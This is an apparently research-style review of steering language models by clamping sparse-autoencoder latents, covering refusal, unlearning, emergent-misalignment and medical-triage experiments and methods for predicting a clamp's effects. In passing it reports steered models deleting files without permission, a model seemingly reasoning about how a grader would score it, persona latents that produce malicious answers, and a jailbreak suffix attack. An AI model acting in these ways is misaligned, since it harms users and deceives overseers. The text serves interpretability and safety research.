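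In some other scenarios, moderate steering increased the misbehaviour and stronger steering led to refusals. Anthropic's explanation is that the latent represents both the risky action and a negative judgement of it, so moderate steering makes the action more salient, while stronger steering activates the judgement enough to stop the action. The refusals began well below the strengths at which the text became incoherent, so a breakdown of the model doesn't explain them.

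As support, Anthropic compared the latent's direction with emotion vectors. The ten most similar were all negative and intense, including "hateful", "disgusted" and "enraged". The similarities are small, about 0.13 for the top three, but the "short" latent was just as weakly aligned with the S probe, and the model still relied on that small overlap. Projecting the negative emotions out of the risky-code direction and steering again would show whether they cause the refusals. Without that test, the model could equally well have learned in training to refuse whenever it represents code as unsafe.

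The emotion vectors, which are not SAE latents, also had side effects. Steering towards "peaceful" or "relaxed" made the model deliberate less and take more destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. Steering towards frustration or paranoia had the opposite effect. In runs without steering, Anthropic found that positive emotion vectors were more active before destructive actions than before harmless pauses for thought. This makes it less likely that the steering result comes only from unnatural activation values.

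It is unclear whether the emotion vectors represent something like emotions or the kinds of situation in which those emotions usually occur. *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (Peiris, 2026) proposes a test to decide between the two. Peiris points out that Anthropic did not report emotion vectors and SAE latents together for the episodes most relevant to alignment. Reporting both for the same episodes would have let readers compare the two explanations directly.

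During training, Anthropic also found that the effect of steering with a latent often changed between versions of the model, so a clamp that passes a test on one version needs to be retested on the next. The SAE may also lack a latent for the behavior of interest. When the model seemed to be thinking about how a grader would score it, a tool that describes activations in words detected this but the SAE did not. Anthropic suspects that its dictionaries were too small to include such a latent.

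Steering has also briefly reached a product. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) recounts in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* that Anthropic announced in June 2026 that it would modify some requests and steer the model to avoid helping with the development of frontier models, and that it would not tell the user in this narrow set of cases. After strong criticism, the company replaced this approach within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model. Users could not have told a side effect of hidden steering from an ordinary mistake.

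### OpenAI's persona latents

When developers fine-tune a model on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, it can start to give malicious answers to unrelated questions, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) used an SAE with 2.1 million latents to look for its cause in GPT-4o.

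The researchers first picked the 1,000 latents whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning. They added each latent's decoder direction at every token, scaled to 0.4 times the length of a typical activation, and kept the 40 that produced the most misaligned answers. For each of these, they tried strengths from 0.05 to 0.75 and chose the highest that kept incoherent answers to 10% or less. Ten latents remained after this step. The strongest, number 10, is active on the speech of morally questionable characters, and the researchers call it the "toxic persona" latent.

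Adding this direction made the original GPT-4o give misaligned answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The second result is important because the researchers had selected the latents for their effect on the original model. Choosing the best 10 out of 1,000 on one test exaggerates how well they do on that test, but it doesn't guarantee that subtracting them will suppress misaligned answers in a different model. The other candidates serve as a rough control, since the researchers applied them at the same strength and they had less effect.

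The type of misbehaviour varied among the ten latents. The toxic persona latent led to more illegal recommendations but not to more factual errors. A latent for sarcasm and satire did cause factual errors, and one for sarcasm in fiction most affected how often the model gave absurd answers. A single misalignment score would have hidden these differences. No single latent reproduced the pattern of any fine-tuned model, which is consistent with the change being spread over several latents. Their directions are also more alike than those of random latents, so moving activations along one direction also moves them partly along others.

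The limit on incoherence keeps the model usable, but it allows up to 10% of answers to be incoherent, and Wang and colleagues replaced incoherent answers with newly generated ones when they scored misalignment. The limit also does not measure side effects in fluent text. A steered model could lose its knowledge of medicine or become rude and still pass. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), a follow-up on open models, uses the same limit and chooses, for each latent, the strength that produces the most misalignment within it. This rule favours the strongest steering that stays within the limit, which is also where specific off-target effects are likely to be largest.

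### Goodfire's Auto Steer

An outside test of Auto Steer, Goodfire's automatic tool, also measured the side effect on coherence. A user types an instruction such as "be funny", and the tool generates examples with and without the behaviour, finds SAE latents that distinguish them, and chooses a value for each, so it edits several latents at once.

The test covered ten instructions, with 30 questions each, on Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. A language model scored each answer from 1 to 5 for the intended behaviour and for coherence. Auto Steer lowered coherence by about 0.6 points and produced less of the behaviour than adding the instruction to the prompt. Combining the two methods gave the strongest behaviour, about 0.4 points more, but still reduced coherence. When steered to be more creative, one model responded to a request for a story about a magical forest by repeating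 the words "ideas" and "creative".

The choice of latents contributed to that failure, as did the strength. Latents that distinguish creative writing from other writing should lead to more inventive stories, but the chosen latents evidently also promoted the vocabulary of creativity, perhaps because the tool's examples talked about being creative. In another condition, a language model picked three of the ten latents most relevant to the instruction. On the larger Llama, this did better than Auto Steer on both behaviour and coherence.

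The comparison included unsteered answers but not answers steered with random latents, so it can't show how much of the lost coherence came from the particular latents and how much from the size of the edit. It also did not measure knowledge or unrelated opinions. The researcher ran it in January 2025, and Goodfire has since updated its software, so the scores may not describe the current tool.

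## Clamps meant to raise refusal, remove knowledge or correct mistakes

*Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024) measured how much steering harms a model's knowledge, which the Auto Steer test had not measured. The clamp was meant to make Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model, refuse harmful requests more often.

### A refusal latent found from one prompt

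The researchers trained a Top-k SAE with 24,576 latents, 32 active per token, on the residual stream after the model's sixth layer. They asked the model for a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and they listed the 52 latents that were active on at least two tokens of the refusal. To find out which of these could cause refusals, they clamped each one to 12 and ran the model on 250 prompts from Wild Guard, a collection of harmless and harmful requests, some disguised as role-play or hypothetical questions.

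Without a clamp, the model refused 57.5% of the harmful requests in this sample. Clamping latent 22373 raised the rate to 97%, while clamping 39 of the 52 latents left it about the same or lowered it. A clamp of this size therefore does not cause refusals by itself, even on a latent that is active during a refusal. This comparison is a useful control for the effect on refusals, but the researchers did not run it on the benchmarks or test randomly chosen latents.

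The full tests of latent 22373 also covered MMLU, TruthfulQA (questions that people often answer with a popular misconception) and GSM8K (school mathematics):

| Clamp value | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | MMLU | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No clamp | 58.3% | 6.0% | 68.8% | 65.0% | 82.5% |
| 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 58.6% | 60.1% | 70.0% |
| 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 36.0% | 53.8% | 35.6% |

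Raising the clamp value from 10 to 12 increased refusals of harmful requests by about 5 points, but it also increased refusals of harmless requests by 28 points and halved the mathematics score.

The choice of latent also mattered. Clamping latent 20528 to 12 as well led the model to refuse 79.1% of harmful requests and only 19.5% of harmless ones. GSM8K accuracy stayed at 76.9%, but MMLU accuracy still fell to 57.5%.

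### Wrong answers without refusals

O'Brien and colleagues looked for refusals in the benchmark answers and found none. The scores fell because the steered model gave more wrong answers. When asked how many of a building's 120 flats were empty if three quarters were occupied, it answered 270. On MMLU it chose option C far more often than before, but that can't explain the losses on GSM8K, which isn't multiple choice.

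The results for Llama 3.1 8B show even more clearly that a clamp can reduce capability much more than it increases refusals of harmless requests. With one refusal latent clamped to 3, the model refused 16% of Wild Guard's harmless requests, but its GSM8K score fell from 78.9% to 7.1%.

The drop in benchmark scores must come from moving activations along the latent's decoder direction, not from reconstruction error. The researchers added the error term back after the clamp. They also ran Phi-3 Mini on SAE reconstructions without any clamp, and it scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K, close to the original model.

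It is less clear whether the benchmark losses come from the refusal direction in particular or from the size of the push. O'Brien and colleagues also amplified latent 216, which makes the model talk about Western philosophy, and this could reduce benchmark scores even more. The steered model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. So the losses are not specific to refusal, which fits the finding of Durmus and colleagues that 29 different latents had the same safe range. But two hand-picked latents are a small sample, and clamping random latents to the same values would give a better estimate of the damage that any push of this size causes.

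O'Brien and colleagues tried to limit the damage by multiplying the latent's value instead of clamping it, which should leave text unrelated to refusal unaffected. MMLU hardly changed with a factor of 100, but it fell to 43.7% with 250 and to 1.8% with 500, far below the 25% expected from guessing. They conclude that the latent is weakly active on ordinary benchmark questions. But they describe the multiplied value as the "pre-activation". If this means the value before the Top-k selection, it could be nonzero even where the SAE sets the latent to zero, and the result would be weaker evidence that the latent is active on these questions.

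Clamping worked better when an outside classifier decided which prompts to apply it to. With the latent clamped to 12 only on prompts the classifier marked as unsafe, the model refused 85.9% of harmful requests and 9.1% of harmless ones, and scored 66.2% on MMLU. The clamp itself was no more precise than before. It didn't damage the benchmark scores because the classifier left it off for those prompts.

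Lower clamp values looked promising against an attack that appends an optimised string of characters to a harmful request so that the model begins its answer with "Sure". Clamping latents 22373 and 20528 to 6 reduced the attack's success rate from 54% to 3%, while the GSM8K score fell by less than a point and the MMLU score by 7 points. But the researchers had optimised the strings against the unsteered model. Such strings may stop working after any change to the activations, so this result should also be compared with the effect of clamping random latents.

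### Clamps with a trigger

Whether to clamp a latent can also depend on its own activation. Researchers have tried this for unlearning, which aims to stop a model from using certain knowledge without harming the rest of what it knows. They usually test it on WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions used as a proxy for hazardous knowledge.

Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024), in *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, set a latent to a negative value wherever it was active and otherwise left it alone. With the error kept, this rule is

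$$x' = \begin{cases} x - \big(c + f_i(x)\big)\, d_i & \text{if } f_i(x) > t, \\ x & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $-c$ is the clamp value and the threshold $t$ is zero. Farrell and colleagues do not say what they did with the error term.

In a case study on an early 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, researchers clamped a latent for evolution and natural selection while the model answered a biology question. When they ablated the latent by clamping it to 0, the model still gave the right answer with a probability above 99%. When they clamped it to between about −18 and −20, the model gave a wrong answer with equal confidence. The information evidently survived the ablation, perhaps in other latents or in the error term, so the negative clamp looks more like overriding the knowledge than removing it.

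As a control, they kept the original latents as triggers but pushed the activations along the directions of randomly chosen latents. In Gemma 2 2B, this made unlearning much less effective and did more damage to the model's predictions on ordinary text. In the older Gemma model, random directions worked just as well as the biology ones. The biology latents in that model were apparently useful only for recognising the text, and any large push was enough to spoil the answer.

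In *Don't Forget It! Conditional Sparse Autoencoder Clamping Works for Unlearning*, Khoriaty, Shportko and colleagues (2025) tried two clamping methods on Gemma 2 2B. They selected latents that were often active on hazardous biology texts and rarely on harmless ones. Their "Clamp Prime" sets such a latent to −300 when its activation exceeds a threshold slightly above zero. Their "Refusal Clamp" uses ten of these latents only as triggers. If any of them exceeds 0.05, it sets a different latent, labelled as related to refusal, to −500. They compared these methods with RMU, which fine-tunes a model to scramble its activations on hazardous text.

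| Method | Correct on hazardous questions | Correct on harmless questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 57.1% |
| RMU | 31.5% | 58.3% |
| Clamp Prime | 29.9% | 55.2% |
| Refusal Clamp | 27.2% | 53.5% |

Both clamps brought accuracy on hazardous questions closer to the 25% expected from guessing than RMU did, but they also lowered accuracy on harmless questions by 2 to 4 points. The true loss could be larger, because the harmless questions were about history, geography, ageing and computer science. The trigger latents listed by Khoriaty and colleagues have labels such as respiratory health and safety rules for public spaces, so the clamps would probably act more often on everyday medical questions.

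The name "Refusal Clamp" is misleading as well. Setting a refusal latent to −500 should make refusals rarer if the latent is labeled correctly. In a small test with adversarial prompts, the clamped model produced gibberish, which suggests that the clamp simply disrupts the model. Clamping a random latent to −500 would test this, but Khoriaty and colleagues report no such control. They also don't say whether they kept the error term. If they dropped it, poor reconstruction could account for some of the lost accuracy.

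It is also uncertain whether the raised threshold helped. The settings printed for the best Clamp Prime model specify the ordinary comparison with zero.

### Inputs on which the trigger is silent

Feature absorption can prevent a triggered clamp from activating. Suppose a dictionary has a general latent for infectious diseases, but a latent for "measles" has absorbed the general concept on that word. The general latent's activation is then zero on "measles", so the rule above returns $x' = x$ and the clamp has no effect there, however large $c$ is.

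A clamp without a trigger would affect "measles", but it would also affect unrelated words, as in the example of "short". With a trigger, the clamp skips unrelated words because the latent is inactive on them, but it also skips absorbed words because the latent is inactive on those too. With partial absorption, the latent is weakly active, so a threshold above zero can exclude inputs that a threshold of zero would include.

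Using several trigger latents helps if the absorbing latent is one of them. But Farrell and Khoriaty both ranked latents by how often they were active on hazardous text. A latent for a single word is rarely active, so it will tend to rank below the general latents and may not be selected. The damage from absorption may be limited because a question contains many tokens, and the clamp can still act on others. Neither study reports how often absorption kept its trigger latents from activating.

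Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, prove a bound that makes the cost of a missed trigger explicit. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of hazardous inputs that a detector misses, and $L_{\max}$ the most knowledge that one input can leak. If the intervention blocks all leakage whenever it acts, then

$$\text{average leakage} \le \epsilon\, L_{\max} .$$

If absorption keeps every trigger latent from firing on 20% of hazardous inputs, even a perfect clamp could leave up to 20% of the maximum leakage. Li and colleagues rely less on any single latent by training a classifier on the activity of many latents across the text. When the classifier detects a hazardous topic, the system answers "I don't know" instead of clamping anything.

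Muhamed, Bonato and colleagues (2025), in *SAEs Can Improve Unlearning*, keep the clamp but pool the evidence for it. For a text of $T$ tokens and a set $S$ of selected latents, they calculate the share of tokens on which at least one of the latents is active:

$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{T} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } j \in S \text{ has } f_j(x_t) > 0\big].$$

They usually set the threshold so that 95% of ordinary texts stay at or below it. When a text exceeds the threshold, they clamp all the selected latents to a negative value on every token, including tokens where the latents are inactive. The clamp therefore still applies to an absorbed word if enough of the surrounding words activate the latents.

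On hazardous biology questions that Gemma 2 2B originally answered correctly in every order of the options, this method reduced accuracy to 29.6%, compared with 59.2% for Farrell's method and 50.0% for RMU. Accuracy on similarly selected harmless questions stayed above 99%. Some of the improvement may come from reaching absorbed words, but Muhamed and colleagues also selected the latents differently, which by itself lowered accuracy on hazardous questions by about 8%. They include no random latents in their main comparisons and do not say whether the edit keeps the error term. Testing the method separately on questions with absorbed and unabsorbed key words would show how much the pooled trigger helps with absorption.

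### Hazard latents in medical triage

In *Interpretability without actionability* (March 2026), Basu, Patel and colleagues tried to use latents to correct a model's mistakes. They asked Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct to identify which of 400 patient messages and case notes needed action. Physicians had judged 144 of them to be hazards, such as emergencies or dangerous drug interactions. The model detected 65 of these and missed 79.

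A linear probe on the model's activations did much better, with an AUROC of 0.982. This means it would score a randomly chosen hazard higher than a randomly chosen harmless case about 98% of the time. Basu and colleagues therefore argue that the model represents the hazards internally but fails to act on them.

They trained an SAE with 16,384 latents on layer 14 of 28 and found 3,695 latents whose activity differed significantly between hazards and harmless cases. They clamped the top 20 to their average activation on correctly detected hazards, and then to twice that average. Neither clamp corrected any of the 79 misses or disrupted any of the 65 correct detections. Clamping random latents as a control had no effect either.

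Two other methods took the difference between the average activations on detected and missed hazards and added that vector to the last token's activation. The researchers also tested Steerling-8B, a model with a built-in layer of labelled concepts that users can set directly.

| Method | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard latents, at one or two times the average | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
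| Random latents | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Difference vector, layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Difference vector, layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Steerling-8B, hazard concepts set to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Steerling-8B, random concepts set to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the clamp, but single-layer clamps had large effects in Claude, Llama and Phi-3 Mini. A simpler possible explanation for the complete lack of effect is that the clamp barely changed the latents' values. The researchers chose latents that separate hazards from harmless cases, and the missed cases were also hazards, so these latents may already have been close to their average on detected hazards. That average was also probably low, because it seems to include tokens on which a latent was inactive.

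A random vector of length 1 in layer 23 changed the result in 14 of the 144 hazard cases, correcting 7 and disrupting 7. Clamping 20 latents changed no results, which suggests that the edit was tiny or that a software error kept it from taking effect. Either measuring how far the clamp moved the activations or raising the clamp value until the output changed would show which.

Basu and colleagues also used an unusual SAE. They trained it on only 62,662 tokens, all from the 400 test cases, whereas O'Brien and colleagues used about 2 billion. On average, 1,455 latents were active per token, so each probably carried only a small part of any concept. Basu and colleagues rebuilt the residual stream through the decoder and do not mention an error term, so they may have left it out.

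The latents may not have represented hazards. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazard cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless cases came from real patient records. A probe that detected only the source of a text would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. Some of the 3,695 "hazard" latents could therefore represent the physician's writing style, and there would be no reason to expect clamping those to make the model recommend urgent care.

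At least 40 of the 79 misses were scoring errors. Basu and colleagues counted a hazard as detected if the answer contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor". This missed answers that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider". A better list of phrases raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 105. The difference vectors may therefore partly capture how the model phrases its advice. The researchers also calculated these vectors from the cases they tested them on, which probably inflates the results.

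The comparison of methods does not report how many of the 256 harmless cases became false alarms, which are the equivalent of the harmless requests that Phi-3 Mini refused. This omission matters because an intervention that made the model recommend urgent care to everyone would correct every missed hazard and keep every correct detection.

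## Predicting what a clamp will do before making it

Basu and colleagues chose their hazard latents because the latents' activity differed between hazards and harmless cases. Many other researchers also choose latents by the text that activates them, then use those latents to change what the model writes. Guo and colleagues explain why a latent's activity need not predict its effect on the output and test a way to estimate that effect in advance.

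### Two latents for one sentence

Gemma 2 9B completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 34.9% of the time. For questions of this kind, Guo and colleagues ranked latents by how much their activity helps predict the model's confidence in the right answer across many prompts. The ranking method, which accounts for correlations between latents, selected 39 latents. They then ablated latents one at a time at every token except the first, keeping the error term.

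Ablating the top-ranked latent changed the probability of "Turkish" only to 0.353, while ablating the 23rd-ranked latent raised it to 0.403. The edit to the top-ranked latent was four times as large, so edit size doesn't explain the difference. Sentences about Lebanon and Italy gave the same pattern with smaller changes.

This example shows what can happen, but not how often. Guo and colleagues found it with a selection rule they wrote after seeing their overall results, and it was the only case that met the rule's conditions.

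### Multiplying the edit by the gradient

The gradient of an output $F$ contains the rate at which $F$ changes with each coordinate of the activations. A small edit $\Delta$ therefore changes $F$ by about $\Delta \cdot \nabla F$. Guo and colleagues call the average of this product over prompts the intervention attribution:

$$\alpha(\Delta) = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(H) \cdot \nabla F(H)\big].$$

Here $H$ stands for the activations at all tokens but the first, and $F$ is the log-probability of the correct answer, rescaled for each task. If an experimenter clamps latent $i$ to $c$ with a frozen error, the edit at token $t$ is $(c - f_{i,t})\, d_i$. With $g_t$ for the gradient at that token, the attribution becomes

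$$\alpha = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(c - f_{i,t}\big)\; d_i \cdot g_t\Big].$$

One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to adjust a model's weights, gives the gradient at every token of a prompt. The experimenter can use this gradient to estimate the effect of clamping any latent in the dictionary without running the model again. On the Turkey sentence, the estimated change in rescaled log-probability was 0.012 for the first ablation and the actual change was 0.015. For the second ablation, the estimate was 0.224 and the actual change was 0.201.

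### Why recorded activations can't settle the effect

Guo and colleagues prove that no statistic computed from recorded activations and outputs can predict an edit's effect if the edit moves the activations in a direction in which the recorded ones never varied.

Suppose we have recorded the activation $(x, y)$ and the output on two prompts. On the first, the activation is $(0, 0)$ and the output is 0. On the second, the activation is $(1, 0)$ and the output is 1. The model might compute $F = x$, $F = x + 5y$ or $F = x - 5y$, since all three fit both records. If we add 1 to $y$, the output changes by 0, 5 or −5 respectively. Any correlation, rank test or probe fitted to the records gives the same result in all three cases, so none of them can determine even the sign of the effect.

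The general proof follows the same steps. Let $V$ be the space spanned by the differences between recorded activations, and let $x_1$ be one of these activations. Take any vector $\zeta$ perpendicular to $V$ and define a second function,

$$F_\zeta(x) = F(x) + \zeta \cdot (x - x_1).$$

At every recorded activation, $x - x_1$ lies in $V$, so the added term is zero and both functions produce the same records. But the gradient of the second function is larger by $\zeta$, so the attribution changes by $\bar{u} \cdot \zeta$, where $\bar{u}$ is the average edit. If part of $\bar{u}$ lies outside $V$, we can choose $\zeta$ to give the attribution any value.

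This condition held by a wide margin in the experiments. Guo and colleagues compared prompts within groups of at most eleven that shared a task, an answer and a length. Eleven points span at most ten directions, while an activation vector in these models has 768 to 4,096 dimensions. The part of a typical steering edit outside $V$ was more than 99.9% as long as the whole edit.

Activations from a larger and more varied set of prompts would span more directions, and if they varied in every direction, the proof would no longer apply. The proof also treats $F$ as unknown, but anyone with access to a model's weights can calculate the gradient directly.

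### Three ways for a probe to go wrong

Guo and colleagues also compare the attribution with a prediction from a linear probe. They fit a straight line to the output as a function of $d_i \cdot h$, the last token's activation measured along the latent's direction. Multiplying the slope of this line by the average change that an edit makes to $d_i \cdot h$ gives the predicted effect $\rho$. They prove that the difference between the two is exactly

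$$\rho - \alpha = s + c - e .$$

The first term, $s$, is the Stein residual, which arises when the output responds nonlinearly, so that the slope of a line fitted to the recorded points differs from the model's average local slope. The omitted-variable term, $c$, arises when several variables change together on ordinary text but the edit changes only some of them. The term $e$ is the covariance between the edit and the gradient. It matters for ablation because ablation removes more on prompts where the latent is more active, and the model may also be more sensitive on those prompts.

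Their appendix has a small example of each. The column with the actual change comes from applying each edit in full:

| Recorded activations | Output | Edit | Probe's prediction | Attribution | Actual average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 or 1, equally often | $x^3$ | Add 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two coordinates that are always equal | The second coordinate | Add 1 to the first | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 or 2, equally often | $x^2/4$ | Set to 0 | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

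The second row resembles a concept spread over several latents. If two latents are always active together and the model uses only one of them, separate probes will predict an effect for both.

In the third row, the probe's prediction is exact and the attribution is twice the true change. Ablation moves the activation from 2 to 0, and 0 also occurs in the records, so the line through the recorded points gives the correct change. The attribution uses only the gradient at the starting point, which is 1, but the gradient falls to 0 as the activation decreases. A probe can therefore be accurate when an edit takes the model to a state that ordinary text also produces.

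### Ablations in four models

Guo and colleagues tested both predictions on GPT-2, two sizes of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each. The tasks ranged from naming a country's capital to subtracting two-digit numbers. The researchers ablated the selected latents one at a time and compared the change on each prompt with the two predictions:

| Model | Right sign, gradient | Right sign, probe | Correlation with actual change, gradient | Correlation with actual change, probe |
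|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 | 0.20 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 | 0.42 |

The probes got the sign right less than half the time, which is worse than random guessing, because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong whenever the ablation had some effect. The probes used only the last token, so they predicted no change for the many latents that were active only on earlier tokens. Probes that averaged over all tokens rarely predicted no change, but their sign was still the opposite of the attribution's for about 16% of latents on Llama and about half on the Gemma models. So the large gap in the table makes probes in general look weaker than they are, though they are still unreliable on Gemma.

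The correlations show that the gradient predicts the size of the change less reliably than its direction, at least on the Gemma models.

The researchers also steered with very small steps, and the attribution matched the actual effect almost perfectly. But these steps typically changed the answer's probability by well under 0.1%, so the match mostly confirms that the gradients were correct. The probes typically overstated the effects of the same steps by a factor of 130 to 400.

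Finally, they ablated sets of up to ten latents. In all 28 combinations of model and task, sets chosen by attribution had a larger effect on new prompts than sets chosen by correlation, a rank test or probe slopes. Attribution also beat the ranking from the Turkey example in 23 combinations, but the average advantage was too uncertain to rule out chance. An experimenter may also not want the largest effect, because removing a latent that the model relies on for many purposes could change the answer a lot but reveal little about the concept.

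### Edits as large as real clamps

A gradient approximates the effect of small edits, but clamps often set a latent beyond its ordinary range. To test how far the attribution remains useful as edits grow, Guo and colleagues added multiples of each latent's highest observed activation at the last token.

At the maximum, the attribution still had the right sign for 93 to 98% of latents, depending on the model and the method of choosing latents. Its size was off by more than half for 4 to 24% of latents at the maximum, and for 39 to 74% at five times the maximum. The attribution may be less accurate for a real clamp, because the researchers averaged each push with an equal push in the opposite direction, which cancels part of the curvature.

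The ability to pick out the most effective latent declined faster. For each of the 28 combinations, Guo and colleagues checked whether the latent with the highest attribution also had the largest effect per unit of push:

| Size of the push | Combinations in which attribution picked the right latent |
|---|---|
| One standard deviation of ordinary variation | 28 of 28 |
| The latent's maximum activation | 16 |
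| Twice the maximum | 10 |
| Five times the maximum | 5 |

Choosing at random would be right in about 3 combinations. Anthropic clamped the Golden Gate Bridge latent to ten times its maximum activation, and attribution might be no better than chance at that value.

Adding up the predictions for individual latents can also fail. On the sentence about Italy, the researchers ablated two sets of ten latents. The summed estimates predicted that both ablations would make "Italian" more likely, but both made it less likely.

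In principle, we can correct for curvature by averaging the gradient over the whole path of the edit:

$$F(x + \Delta) - F(x) = \int_0^1 \Delta \cdot \nabla F(x + s\Delta)\, ds .$$

In the third toy example, the gradient falls steadily from 1 to 0 and averages 0.5. Multiplying that average by the edit of −2 gives the correct change of −1 on the prompts where the latent is active. But each path is specific to one latent, and each point on it requires another run of the model, so an experimenter might as well make the clamp and observe the result. Attribution is more useful for narrowing thousands of latents down to a few worth clamping.

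Even a perfect prediction of an edit's effect would not show that the edit is a clean intervention. For example, attribution correctly predicts that ablating the "starts with S" latent on "short" has zero effect, even though the model uses the word's first letter.

### Choosing latents by the words they promote

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, choose latents with a single trial edit. They first multiply a latent's decoder direction by the model's unembedding matrix, which gives a score for each token. They take the 20 highest-scoring tokens as the ones the latent should promote. The latent's input score is the share of its top activating tokens that appear in this list.

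For the output score, they give the model the neutral phrase "In my experience," and raise the latent strongly. They then take whichever of the 20 tokens the model now ranks highest and calculate

$$P = \Big(1 - \frac{r}{|\mathcal{V}|}\Big)\, p ,$$

where $r$ is the token's rank, $p$ its probability and $|\mathcal{V}|$ the size of the vocabulary. The output score is the increase in $P$ over the unsteered model.

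In Gemma 2, latents in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed, and few latents scored high on both. One latent in layer 8 is active on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but raising it never made the model write sensibly about anything primary. At high strength, the model repeated "school", as if continuing the phrase "primary school". A latent in layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

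Unlike the gradient, this test uses a large edit, but it covers only one prompt and one next token. It can't distinguish a latent that leads to sensible sentences about hair from one that makes the model repeat "hair" indefinitely. Arad and colleagues also leave out the error term when they steer, so poor reconstruction can affect the results.

They then returned to the *AxBench* concepts on Gemma 2 9B and kept only latents with an output score of at least 0.1, which gave average steering scores of 0.546 in layer 20 and 0.470 in layer 31. They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, which is roughly right relative to the published scores of 0.191 and 0.140. But their own run without the filter scored 0.293 and 0.387, so the filter accounts for gains of only 86% and 21%. Each concept in the benchmark has one latent, so removing a latent also removes its concept from the average.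 The filter therefore identifies concepts that an SAE can steer well, but doesn't improve steering for the others.

*Does higher interpretability imply better utility?* (2025) instead ranks latents by how much steering changes the model's confidence in its next tokens, and this ranking did better than the output score on all three models in the study.

### Reading the weights

Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, choose latents without using prompts. They compare each latent's encoder vector with the model's input embeddings to find the tokens likely to activate it. They then compare its decoder direction with the output matrix to find the tokens it promotes. They flag a latent if its top tokens are similar in spelling and meaning and stand out clearly from the rest of the vocabulary. About a quarter of the latents in the two Gemma models passed this test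 for output tokens. In Llama, the share rose from almost none in the early layers to more than half in the last.

To check the effect, they ablated up to 100 flagged latents per layer, each on the prompt where it was most active. For comparison, they ablated an unflagged latent active on the same token. Ablating the flagged latent changed the score of its top token more in 88 to 100% of pairs. The median changes were 0.8 to 7.1 for flagged latents and 0.02 to 0.13 for unflagged ones.

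Part of this gap comes from the experiment's design. The score is for a token that the flagged latent should promote, and nobody expected the other latent to affect it. Liu and Deng matched the lengths of the decoder directions, but the size of an ablation also depends on the latent's activation. The flagged latent was at its peak activation, while the other only had to be active. Comparing edits of equal size would be fairer.

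Liu and Deng also identify latents that mainly affect which tokens the next layer attends to. Such a latent can have a large effect without promoting any recognisable word, so a list of its top tokens would not reveal that effect.

### Choosing by neighbours

When Liu and colleagues added close neighbours to a list of top-ranked latents, steering improved slightly. Adding random latents from the same pool did worse, by 2 to 6 percentage points on one task with Gemma 2 2B, so the improvement did not come from the longer list alone. In the larger Gemma 3 12B, adding neighbours helped in 11 of 12 combinations of task and ranking method.

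But similar directions did not always have related labels. When the task was to make answers less toxic, a latent for strong anger had sensible neighbours, such as one for profanity, with a cosine similarity of only 0.20. A latent for differing values in relationships had a much closer neighbour, at 0.44, but its label concerned programming errors. If that label is right, the method also pushes answers towards a subject unrelated to toxicity. Liu and colleagues measured success and fluency, so their results would not show this side effect.

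In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) used a latent's neighbours to predict how strong an edit has to be. For each latent, they found the smallest edit strength that raised a model's refusal rate by 10 percentage points. Latents with many similar decoder directions nearby tended to need weaker edits. The rank correlation was −0.55 in layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B but only −0.29 in the same layer of Gemma 2 2B, and it disappeared in a deeper layer.

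Khan and colleagues' explanation is that the push also reaches the latent's neighbours, which helps if these promote refusal too. If the neighbours promote something else, a latent that is easy to steer could also have more side effects, but their study left such effects to later work.

### Predicting side effects

Of these studies, only *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) tries to predict side effects. For 300 latents from each of four models, Duan added the latent's decoder direction once at the last token. Collateral change was the number of latents in a later SAE that changed by more than 0.05, divided by the size of the effect on the model's output scores. Duan also measured whether each latent changed the output consistently across texts.

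A regression then predicted both results from properties available before steering, such as how crowded the decoder directions are and which latents are usually active together. These predictions were better than predictions from a latent's frequency or typical activation alone. To test their practical value, Duan used them to select latents expected to steer cleanly or badly, and tried both groups on new text:

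| Model | More consistent effects | Less collateral change |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Yes | Yes |
| Pythia-70M | Yes | Not confirmed |
| Gemma 2 2B | No | Partly |
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Yes |

The most useful property also differed between models. Duan concludes that the procedure transfers to new models better than any particular predictor, so an experimenter would have to refit the regression for each model and dictionary.

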